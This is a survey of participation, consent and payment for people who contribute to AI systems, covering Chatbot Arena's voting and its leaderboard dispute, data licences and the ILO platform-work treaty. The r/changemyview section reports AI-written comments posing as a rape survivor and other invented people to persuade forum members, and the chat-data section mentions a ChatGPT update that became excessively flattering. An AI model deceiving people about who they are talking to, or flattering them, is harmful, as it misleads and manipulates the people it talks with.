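All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers was much less successful, and one interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting any collaborations. Another interviewee said that an unexpected offer of money from a university can look like strange marketing, and that researchers are "always working in the wake of" whatever their university has done to a community before. But this interviewee kept making cold calls, because relying on friends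 means hearing from "the same people with the same interests".

Good intermediaries know whom to ask and can warn researchers when a plan is insulting. They also have their own priorities and limited staff, and their work needs funding. Rules meant to protect people can lead to their exclusion. One interviewee left out a group of people affected by a project because obstacles such as ethics board approval could have added years to the work, and regretted it.

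Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said that tools they had built for non-profits were no longer in use. Sometimes the researchers had moved to other universities, and sometimes the organisation had changed how it collected data. Partners could still gain in other ways, for example through funding or better records. A sample of five, chosen partly from the interviewers' own networks, can't show how often tools get abandoned, and the study included no interviews with community members. The finding is still worrying, because these researchers cared enough about participation to build lasting partnerships.

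### Data contributors and the power to refuse

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and adapted Arnstein's ladder into three steps that build on each other. People first need to understand what they are contributing to, then be able to agree or refuse, and finally have some influence over what happens.

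The researchers and developers they spoke to often acted as brokers. One, who was building farming tools, brought in agricultural advisers because farmers feared that the technology would disrupt their way of working. This worked with a group he could visit. A researcher who trained models on public datasets could not visit the people whose data she used, so she wrote articles online in the hope of reaching them, but said the effort felt "hollow".

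Data workers often didn't know what their tasks were for. Katie labelled images on Amazon Mechanical Turk without thinking much about their purpose, until one task involved tagging photographs of border crossings. She could always refuse tasks, but that meant little when she didn't know what they were for. She also said that most workers skip long consent forms because "time is money", so a longer form would not have helped her.

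Fiona, a content moderator, gave her consent. At her interview, the company showed her sample material and said the job might be slightly challenging. It then had her moderate extremely violent videos of the war in her home country, and she had no way to withdraw her consent to that part of the work.

Falen's job shows that an employer can do better. She is a mental health specialist who labels therapy sessions for an AI company, and when she finds one too distressing, she can tell the company and get an easier one instead. Ajmani and colleagues describe her as a rare case. Her clinical training may give her more bargaining power than most data workers have, but swapping sessions costs the company very little.

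## Deployed systems that use volunteers or people who were not asked

Fiona and Falen knew they were working for somebody. Many other people evaluate AI systems in their spare time or while trying to get something else done, and some never learn that they did.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a request and compare two chatbots' answers, as in the Basque contest. Visitors learn which models wrote the answers only after voting. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became the standard public ranking of chatbots.

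Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model because counting wins would unfairly favor AI models that met weak opponents. This statistical method gives each AI model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Suppose A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 fit these results, since 9/(9+3) and 3/(3+1) both equal 75%. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 9/(9+1), or 90%, of votes, even if nobody has compared them. With hundreds of models, a computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The site converts these strengths into scores such as 1,069.

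Most votes hardly affect the ranking, so losing a few at random would rarely matter, but a close race can depend on very few. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing just those, 0.003% of the total, could change the top model.

### What Arena tells voters

Arena says in its *FAQ* that it shares conversations in public research datasets and privately with AI developers, after removing details that could identify anyone. It also says it earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI labs. In return, voters get free use of the models, sometimes before release and under a codename, and a public ranking that can help them choose one.

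Arena's legal documents give it more freedom than the FAQ suggests. Under the *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own what they write but grant the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use it, earn revenue from it and pass those rights on. Browsing the site counts as agreeing to these terms. Under the *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may give prompts, votes and other personal information to AI developers, who may use them to improve their own products. The company may also publish personal information, and the policy contains no general promise to remove identifying details first.

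Users in Europe and some US states can ask Arena to delete their data, but Arena warns that it may be unable to verify the identity of people who have no account. Someone who voted without registering may therefore have no practical way to withdraw their data.

The terms also forbid users from accepting payment for votes. This rule is presumably meant to stop developers from buying a high rank, but it also means that anyone who votes on Arena must do so unpaid.

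### Private tests and unequal access to the votes

Some developers get much more from the voters than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records covering two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few companies privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic labs in those months.

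Choosing the best of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the normal margin of error. But that error gives companies that can discard their lower scores an advantage over companies with only one attempt.

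The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues found large gains in simulations, but their paper gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also thinks it is good to help developers find their best model.

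Singh and colleagues also estimated who received the data, based on how often each developer's models appeared:

| Models | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's models (part of the proprietary share) | 20.4% |
| Google's models (mostly part of the proprietary share) | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

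Arena complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. The two open categories in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the distribution is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers, that any developer may test privately if there is capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

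The data can be valuable to whoever gets it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On a test made from Arena requests, the model's win rate against one of Meta's models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its results on a general knowledge exam fell slightly. The experiment suggests that visitors' requests help developers to please similar visitors. But, as Arena pointed out, an AI judge scored the test, not the public, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard.

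Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result. The team was also experimenting on Arena's voters. They didn't tell Arena that the two copies were identical, and the voters couldn't have known either. They used only two copies to limit the demand on voters' time, a concern that rarely comes up in debates about the leaderboard.

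Arena promised to label retired models more clearly and to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It now requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release (Arena, 2026). It has not adopted the researchers' main proposal, which was to publish every private score. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first public reply for not addressing that proposal. Anyone who voted on one of Meta's discarded versions did free product testing that added little to the public ranking.

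### From university project to company

Early voters on Chatbot Arena were helping academics. In LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, written before the project became a business, the organisers described their "commitment to open science" and pointed to the votes and one million user requests they had shared.

The founders formed a company in April 2025. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, nearly triple the valuation in its first funding round in May 2025 (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

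### Is unpaid voting exploitative?

There is a good case that unpaid voting on chatbot answers isn't exploitative. A vote takes moments, nobody depends on voting for income, and people who dislike the terms can use another chatbot. Many visitors presumably come for an answer and would have read at least one anyway. Payment might also make the votes worse, as when prizes led some Basque participants to rush. By Wertheimer's competitive-price test, a fair price for an ordinary vote may be close to zero, because so many people are happy to vote for free.

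The opposing argument starts from how unequal the benefits are. Visitors get some free answers, while the company gets a permanent licence and a business worth billions that could not exist without them. Singh and colleagues observe that commercial companies appear to be the main beneficiaries of this "free human feedback". Individual voters can't see what their contribution earns and can't bargain over it. People who voted in 2023 also had no say in whether a university project became a company. Iris Marion Young describes exploitation as a transfer between groups, so on her account voters could be exploited even if each of them loses little.

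Wages are the wrong remedy because each voter would receive little. Suppose Arena collected 50 million votes a year, a figure invented for illustration. Its $100 million in revenue would then come to $2 a vote before staff and computing costs, so a person who voted 20 times could receive at most $40, and probably far less. The low-wage workers described earlier have a much stronger claim to better pay.

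Voters have a stronger complaint about information and control than about pay. Someone who wanted to help the public compare models may have been helping Meta choose between draft models. Publishing the private scores would address much of this complaint without paying anyone. The argument that votes are nearly worthless is also weaker in languages with few voters, as it was for the Kikuyu raters. Non-English requests rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

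### The r/changemyview experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, to find out how persuasive AI could be outside a laboratory. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The AI-written comments came from accounts that looked like ordinary members'. Unlike Arena's voters, who know that they are judging AI, the forum's members thought they were arguing with people.

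The researchers compared three methods. The simplest gave a language model only the member's post. Another used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas. The third personalised replies using a separate model's guesses about the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on past posts. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments.

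In some comments, the AI invented life stories, posing as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee warned that the study was exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers posted undisclosed AI comments even though the forum's rules banned them. The forum's moderators said that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

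The study came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university and informed the members on 26 April. They wanted the university to:

- prevent publication of the results
- apologise publicly to the members
- investigate how the study got approval
- supervise AI experiments on people more strictly
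- require researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with members

The moderators reported that the university had formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and a ban on publication disproportionate. After the public outcry, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish and that the ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

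The researchers said that telling members would have ruined the experiment and that a person had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. They also argued that the subject was important enough to justify the deception, because others could secretly use the same technique to influence elections or spread hatred, and platforms need to know how well it works.

Members objected that they had come to talk to people and had never agreed to be test subjects. Some had told strangers about their lives or reconsidered their beliefs because of invented experiences. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using existing posts from the same forum, without posting anything there.

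The researchers could have asked the community first, even though the need for secrecy kept them from labelling each AI comment. Moderators could have announced a trial month in which some comments would come from AI, let people opt out, and revealed which comments they were at the end. Suspicious members might have behaved differently, making the results less realistic. That drawback matters, but it doesn't entitle researchers to overrule a community that has already banned the method. The human check is also a poor defence, since a comment in which the AI posed as a rape survivor got past it.

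### Feedback buttons and chat data

Users of consumer chatbots know they are talking to AI, but they may not know what companies do with their conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The researchers could not be certain about the training practices because the policies often left out essential information.

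Only some companies let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. Anthropic began to train on consumer conversations in 2025 unless users opted out, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. In the same year, ChatGPT users could opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". But OpenAI's help pages warned that if these users then gave an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company could still train on the whole conversation.

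A user's rating can also affect other people. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update had made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and that a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Users who gave a pleasant answer a thumbs up were not choosing to make the chatbot more flattering for everyone.

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied what companies tell people when they press a feedback button. They inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. Most requests were slight variations on ordinary satisfaction surveys or bug reports. The forms often omitted any explanation of how the user would benefit. The researchers note that a typical promise, that feedback would help improve the model, describes a benefit to the company.

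Some products also showed a privacy notice on their website but not in their mobile app, or gave different information in each. Some forms sent an answer as soon as the user chose an option, without asking for confirmation. Others had no obvious place to report bias or offensive content, so users might not realise that the company wanted such reports.

The researchers then designed a feedback form for eBay, which collaborated on the study, and tested versions of it with 13 eBay users. Some users thought the thumbs only recorded a vote and didn't expect them to open a form. When a scenario involved serious harm, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact support. Several doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problem. The form thanked people and gave them a link to withdraw what they had just sent.

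These 13 people received $50 each for an interview of about an hour, while people who use the finished form will presumably get nothing. That difference is reasonable, because an interview takes much more time and effort than a click. The study is small, all the participants were between 36 and 70, and eBay had an interest in a form that people would like. Frik and colleagues also describe user feedback as a cheap way to improve AI systems, so they did not set out to find reasons to collect less of it.

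Companies can also ask before collecting data. *Public AI Data Flywheel* proposes a system for sharing chats in which users can publish a conversation under terms they choose and separately decide whether to let approved researchers analyse their private chats. It would probably collect far fewer conversations than a system that takes them by default, and the people who opted in might not be typical, but the company would know that they had agreed.

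### What platform records leave out

Platforms can count almost everything their users do. Singh and colleagues used Arena's records to work out which companies received the most data, which the operators had not made obvious to voters. They also found that about a fifth of the requests they examined were duplicates or near-duplicates. Records can also show who is missing. For example, an earlier set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

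Records of what people do are weak evidence of whether they think the exchange is fair. Someone may vote on Arena every day because they support its mission, want free access to expensive models, or don't know it is a company. A low opt-out rate could mean that users are happy to share their chats or that they never found the setting. On r/changemyview, the researchers could count the deltas their comments won, but they could not tell from the deltas that members would be angry when they learned who had written the comments.

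Arena could show a random sample of voters a short summary of who receives their data and how the company makes money, then ask whether they want to continue and what they would change.

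## Proposals for lasting control and shared benefit

Anyone who votes on Arena gives the company a permanent licence to the conversation. Thuy, the fictional activist, gets one payment for labels that a company can use for years. Several proposals would let contributors keep some control after they finish a task, or earn more if their work remains useful.

### The Partnership on AI's principles

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, sets out four principles in its *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement*. Only the first is specific enough for an outsider to check properly. It treats any direct or indirect contribution to an AI system as labour, so developers should ask people for consent, let them opt out and offer to pay those who agree. Arena would fail on pay because its terms forbid voters to accept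 any, and the Zurich researchers on r/changemyview would fail on all three. But the principle sets no amount, so an offer of one cent would meet the pay requirement.

An auditor could partly check the third principle, on participation at every stage of development, by listing the stages and asking which outsiders took part in each. But the principle is only that participation "can be" part of every stage, and the Partnership on AI accepts that most commercial teams are unlikely to develop products jointly with communities. A company that consulted nobody until the week before release would therefore not clearly have broken the principle.

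The other two principles are harder to check. The second calls for policies that reduce inequalities of power but doesn't name any. The fourth is that developers should combine inclusion with aims such as transparency, and that documentation doesn't help if non-technical people can't understand it. A developer could test the documentation by asking a few participants to read it and explain it back.

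### Four approaches to community data

Many African language datasets carry open licences, often because funders insist on them. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) illustrates the risk with a story drawn from conversations with African developers and researchers. Four friends and their collaborators spend months building language data for 20 African languages. Their funder releases the data under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that gives up all rights. A global company then uses the data to build a translation service and charges more than local schools and start-ups can afford. Although everyone has equal permission to use the data, only the company has the staff and computers to do so quickly.

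The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to describe what communities should have. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. CARE supplements the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all of these FAIR conditions while the people it describes have no say in its use.

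A community that adopts CARE still has to write the licence terms, because CARE is not a licence. Three licences show how this might work.

| | Who may use the data | Who pays | Who decides | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE principles | Whoever the community allows | Left to the community | The community | No procedure |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | People whose requests Te Hiku Media approves | No standard fee, but benefits must return to the source | Te Hiku Media, following Māori custom | No published penalty, but Te Hiku Media can refuse access |
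| Esethu licence | Anyone for non-commercial purposes; companies by agreement | Non-African companies | The dataset's curators and their commercial partner | Non-commercial users lose their rights, but regain them by fixing the breach within 30 days of discovering it |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Anyone, on terms that depend on the user's country | Users in high-income countries, in money or other benefits | The dataset's provider | Users lose their rights, but regain them by fixing the breach within 30 days |

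Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, describes itself in *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) as the guardian of its recordings, not their owner. It doesn't release the data openly, but it doesn't want to lock the archive away either. About 84% of the five iwi's members live elsewhere, so it built an online platform where they can hear their own dialect. Because Te Hiku Media holds the recordings, it can turn down a bad request instead of suing somebody later. The disadvantage for outsiders is uncertainty, because its *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) *License* is "a work in progress" that will change as Te Hiku Media sees fit.

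The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users in countries on the World Bank's high-income list. A user in Kenya gets terms much like those of an ordinary Creative Commons licence, but a user in Germany must first give whatever benefit the dataset's provider asks for, such as money, access to computers or a share in building the product.

Accounts of this licence conflict on whether users in developing countries may sell products made with the data within the developing world. Okorie and Omino, who led its design, write that these users may sell such products only outside it. CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped create the licence, gives the same rule in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. But in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) found no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. The reported rule is presumably meant to prevent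 anyone from charging a community for products made with its own language data. Taken literally, it would also stop a Kenyan firm from selling a Dholuo voice assistant to Kenyan clinics.

The dividing line is also debatable. Tarkowski points out that companies in China, home to some of the largest AI developers, don't have to provide any benefit. If China became a high-income country, its users would still have a five-year grace period.

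Lelapa AI, a South African company, preferred to separate Africa from everywhere else, because some developing countries have more power than others. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting licence. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. Other companies pay a fee, and all the proceeds must fund new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language. Speakers benefit through paid recording work, though the new work may not go to the original speakers.

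Rajab and colleagues say that ownership should remain with the people who speak the language. In practice, the dataset's curators act as its stewards, and the published parts of the commercial agreement describe a contract between two parties. The framework includes no body through which the roughly eight million native speakers of isiXhosa could turn down a customer.

### Use and revenue so far

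The Kaitiakitanga licence has the longest record of use. Te Hiku Media, which wrote the licence, has used its archive to build an automatic transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice. With Te Hiku Media's permission, a New Zealand government lab made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab embeds the conditions in each image, report or video so that they stay with the file when someone copies it. These examples don't show how much money has returned to Māori communities.

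The Nwulite Obodo licence covered one dataset in April 2026, a collection of recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. CIPIT's *NOODL* reports that data collectors at Maseno University were the first to apply the licence, in 2025. They chose it in workshops after discussing how to share the data. Tarkowski thinks the benefit-sharing terms need more detail and examples, and that communities may find them hard to enforce. Mozilla commissioned Tarkowski's study and supported the licence's development, so these doubts come from a sympathetic source.

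Esethu's first dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight people. Training a speech recognition model on them reduced the share of words it got wrong on the test recordings from 35.6% to 31.0%. The case that licence fees can pay for more recordings is much weaker. Rajab and colleagues project that the fees could expand the dataset to 893 hours within a year, with 700 speakers and four full-time transcribers. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost and grows by 20% each quarter. A year's revenue would then be about 16% of the original cost (three months each at 1%, 1.2%, 1.44% and 1.73%), enough for about 1.6 more hours of speech at the original cost per hour. The projection must depend on much lower costs or much faster sales, and the paper reports no actual revenue.

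Royalties pay individuals instead of a common fund. Karya, which recruited the raters for Samiksha, promises workers the proceeds when it resells data they made. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in 2023 that this was in addition to a minimum wage of $5 an hour. Royalties depend on a second buyer, though, and Karya cannot resell the data if the first client insists on exclusive use. Even a resale may not bring each person much. If a company paid $20,000 for recordings by 1,000 people and Karya passed on all of it, each person would get $20.

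For now, future income from any of these schemes is a possible bonus and no substitute for fair pay at the start.

### The Participation Ledger

Money is only part of the problem, because participants often never learn whether their advice changed anything. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a Participation Ledger, a structured record that links each contribution to later changes in an AI system. Mushkani's main example is a public consultation in which residents describe a waterfront promenade and an AI model draws it. The pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. If a wheelchair user at the workshop objected, the ledger would handle the objection in five steps:

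1. **Evidence record.** A steward, who acts on the participants' behalf, records the prompt, the objection and the terms on which the participant agreed to share them. A sample entry identifies a resident only as "P12", who received 50 Canadian dollars and agreed to research and design uses for three years. Participants can also allow an organisation to test a model with their contribution but not to train one.
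2. **Influence link.** The developers rewrite the standard prompt and add a rule that pictures must show ramps and unbroken paths. They link both changes to the objection.
3. **Repeatable test.** The developers save a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that participants helped to define. The first version of the model passes, and the organisation switches on image generation.
4. **Capability Voucher.** An updated model fails the same test. The steward issues a voucher that pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the model passes again.
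5. **Participation Credit.** The people behind the test receive a credit for catching the fault. They can stay anonymous, and the organisation's policy or contract determines what a credit is worth.

The repeatable test is the most practical part. Software developers already rerun old tests to make sure that an update hasn't brought back a fault. If a participant's objection becomes a test of this kind, staff who never attended the workshop still have to deal with it. But people have to score the pictures each time, and they need to be paid too. An automatic judge would be cheaper, but GPT-4o did badly on shapes in the study by Johnson and colleagues, so it might misjudge whether a path is unbroken.

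The influence link records what the developers say they changed and why. Cryptographic fingerprints can show whether someone later altered an entry, but not whether an objection was never entered. If the organisation has given a steward the power, the steward could refuse to approve a release until the developers add the missing links.

Vouchers are similarly limited, since a city can pause its own consultation tool but not the same model in another city. Mushkani suggests that public bodies write the ledger into their purchasing contracts, and offers a clause that makes failure to deliver the records a breach of contract. This would work best for a large customer. A small disability organisation that depends on the supplier for funding may find it hard to order a pause.

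Mushkani has not tested the full scheme in deployment. The technical check confirmed only that sample entries fit the proposed data format. Interviews with purchasing staff, community stewards and engineers are still being planned.

### Gaps in four urban projects

Mushkani compared public documents from four existing projects with the ledger's requirements to see what the projects record. AIAI, which produced the Mid-Space dataset, asked Montreal residents to help create and judge pictures of inclusive public spaces. EVADIA+ turns public consultations into planning advice. AI-EDI-Space used people's ratings of photographs to train models that score streets and public spaces. In WeDesign+, participants designed public spaces with an image generator.

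| What Mushkani looked for | Clearly recorded | Mentioned without enough detail | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project recruited people | AIAI, AI-EDI-Space, WeDesign+ | EVADIA+ | None |
| Who played which role | None | All four | None |
| Limits of consent and privacy | None | All four | None |
| What participants earned | WeDesign+ | None | AIAI, AI-EDI-Space, EVADIA+ |
| How contributions changed the system | None | AIAI, AI-EDI-Space, WeDesign+ | EVADIA+ |

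Only WeDesign+, which had 29 participants, reported its payment terms. The Mid-Space dataset contains more than 42,000 annotations, but the project's documents don't specify what the annotators earned. No project fully explained how people could limit the reuse of their contributions, or linked particular contributions to particular changes.

As with the conference papers, a missing record doesn't prove that anyone went unpaid. Mushkani counted unclear statements as missing and didn't look beyond the documents. Mushkani also co-wrote papers from three of the four projects. That makes the gaps more persuasive, since these researchers cared about participation, but an independent coder might have judged some entries differently.

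### Withdrawal after training

Even a complete record can't give people full control once a developer has trained a model on their data. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) describes All Voices, a phone-based platform for collecting translations in African languages. Contributors consent to model training and open release but may withdraw that consent at any time.

Suppose a Yoruba speaker withdraws a translation after a year. The platform can delete its own copy and omit the sentence from the next dataset, but, like the Basque team, it cannot control copies that others have downloaded. All Voices also uses approved translations as the starting point for new ones, so someone may have translated the Yoruba sentence into Igbo, and deleting the Igbo version would remove another person's work.

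The trained model is harder to change. Each training example slightly alters many of the numbers inside it, and these changes mix with those from every other example, so a developer can't find one sentence and delete it. Training a new model without the sentence would work but can be very expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that they remove every trace. Ending a company's licence doesn't undo the training either, although a contract could require the company to stop using the model.

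A contribution is easier to withdraw if it is used only for testing, because the developer can drop it from the next round without changing the model. Organisers should therefore ask separately for permission to use contributions for testing and for training. For training data, they should follow McKee's advice and state the last date for withdrawal, instead of promising that people can withdraw at any time. Some contributors will also have statutory rights over their personal data, regardless of the consent form's terms.

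The ledger keeps a permanent log so that organisations cannot hide embarrassing entries, but this makes it harder for participants to withdraw what they said. Mushkani recommends storing sensitive material elsewhere and keeping only a digital fingerprint of it in the log. An organisation could then delete what someone said while keeping a record that the entry existed.

### Dividing credit and settling disagreements

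The creators of the Nwulite Obodo licence offer a "split sheet", on which contributors agree at the start how to divide the credit. This could work well for five researchers who know one another. It would be harder in a workshop, where nobody knows at the start who will have the useful ideas. For example, one person may dislike the stripes on a guide cane, another may explain why they matter, and a third may suggest the wording of the rule.

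Participation Credits have a different problem. If people earn credits only when their test catches a fault, they get nothing for a test that makes developers careful enough to avoid the fault. Mushkani would also allow credits for routine test runs, but this could encourage people to submit many trivial tests. One proposed safeguard is to give credits only for tests that stay in use for several releases and affect whether a model passes, but this would again exclude a test that every model passes because developers learned from it.

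Paying a group avoids this calculation, but then someone has to speak for the group. Te Hiku Media has a fairly strong claim to that role because the five iwi own it, trustees represent them, and a meeting of elders and other native speakers set its direction in 2013. The Dholuo data collectors made a real choice about their own work, but they did not have a mandate from the language's five million speakers.

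A steward may also have to choose between two reasonable demands. A wheelchair user may want a level crossing, while a blind pedestrian may need a kerb that a cane can detect, so each could contribute a test that the other's preferred street would fail. Recording both objections in the ledger is better than losing one in a majority vote, but the ledger has no rule for choosing between them. An organisation should agree on a procedure for making these choices, including a way to appeal against the steward's decision, before it gives anyone the power to pause a system.

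### When records expose people

Detailed records can help contributors claim credit, but they can also help others identify them. The Esethu recordings come with each speaker's age range, gender, education and location. Only one of the eight speakers was 40, so an acquaintance could probably identify that person without recognising the voice. Similarly, the pseudonym "P12" would offer little protection to the only wheelchair user at the workshop.

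Mushkani warns that organisations could use the ledger to monitor people or punish dissent, which could matter a great deal to someone who criticises a city or an employer. He suggests restricting access and grouping personal details, but those measures make it harder for an outside auditor to check the record. A workable compromise would be to publish the test and its results and let an independent steward keep the names and payment details.

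### Whether developers will go elsewhere

A company that dislikes a licence can look for other data, though its options depend on the language and the kind of data. Rajab and colleagues counted only about 61 hours of publicly available isiXhosa speech, so their ten hours are a useful addition, but a company that refuses to pay for them can still use the rest. Written isiXhosa is much easier to find. Wang and colleagues gathered about 563 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a licence on a small text collection would give speakers little bargaining power.

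Uncertainty may put off more companies than the price. A company can plan for a fee of $5,000, but under the Nwulite Obodo licence it has to ask each provider what benefit to supply. Even Marivate (2026), who co-wrote the Esethu paper, acknowledges in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that fair governance takes time and trust, which slows the growth of datasets. Providers could reduce the delay by publishing a standard price and a few alternatives, such as a set number of hours on the company's computers.

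Some delay is intentional. Tarkowski notes that well-funded companies can turn open data into products before local developers have raised the money to start. Requiring those companies to negotiate gives local developers more time. But speakers lose out if the companies leave and nobody else builds anything.

Restrictive licences can also make more data available, because a team may withhold its data without one. Rajab and colleagues mention a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. The team did not release them because it could not find an African licence that would benefit the people who created the data.

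Restricted access also helps evaluation, because a good score is more likely to reflect real ability if developers can't train on a community's test questions. A community organisation could keep its questions private and charge developers to test each new model. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer would still receive the questions, so the contract would have to forbid keeping them or training on them.

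## Labour and data-protection law

A contract like that helps only communities with enough bargaining power to get one. Labour law could set minimum protections for everyone else, but many data workers fall outside much of it because their contracts classify them as self-employed. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions agree on labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work.

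De Stefano (2026) reports in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that 406 delegates voted for the treaty, 8 voted against and 36 abstained. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so readers may want to check this analysis against the treaty's wording.

### What Convention No. 193 requires

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, requires states that ratify it to put its protections into practice through their own laws, collective agreements or court decisions.

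Article 1 defines a digital labour platform as a company or person that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The work can be online, and a platform worker is anyone who does it for pay, whatever their employment status. Outlier, Clickworker and Microworkers would probably all count as platforms. According to De Stefano, the negotiating record supports excluding websites that only carry job advertisements.

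Under Article 4, states must take steps to prevent accidents, diseases and "any other injuries" to workers' health, which is broad enough to include the secondary trauma that some content moderators develop. Article 5 lets workers leave a situation if they reasonably believe it presents an "imminent and serious danger" to their life or health, and protects them from "undue consequences" for leaving. De Stefano thinks an online worker should be able to use this right to stop looking at harmful content. The right would suit someone who fears that the next video will bring back memories of an assault, but it is harder to apply to a moderator whose symptoms build up over months, because no single post is an imminent danger. Article 4 is more useful to that moderator, since a state could rely on it to require warnings or limits on daily exposure.

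Article 10 requires platforms to pay workers in full and on time, which would help the many people who told Fairwork about missing or late payments. But it guarantees only what the law or the contract already entitles them to. The duty to pay at least the minimum wage applies only to workers in an employment relationship, and only where a minimum wage exists. States need only "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed. A platform could therefore comply with Article 10 while paying a self-employed annotator one cent for an hour's work, as long as that was the agreed rate and it paid on time. The Convention also doesn't settle whether waiting for tasks counts as working time, so even an employee's effective hourly pay depends on national law.

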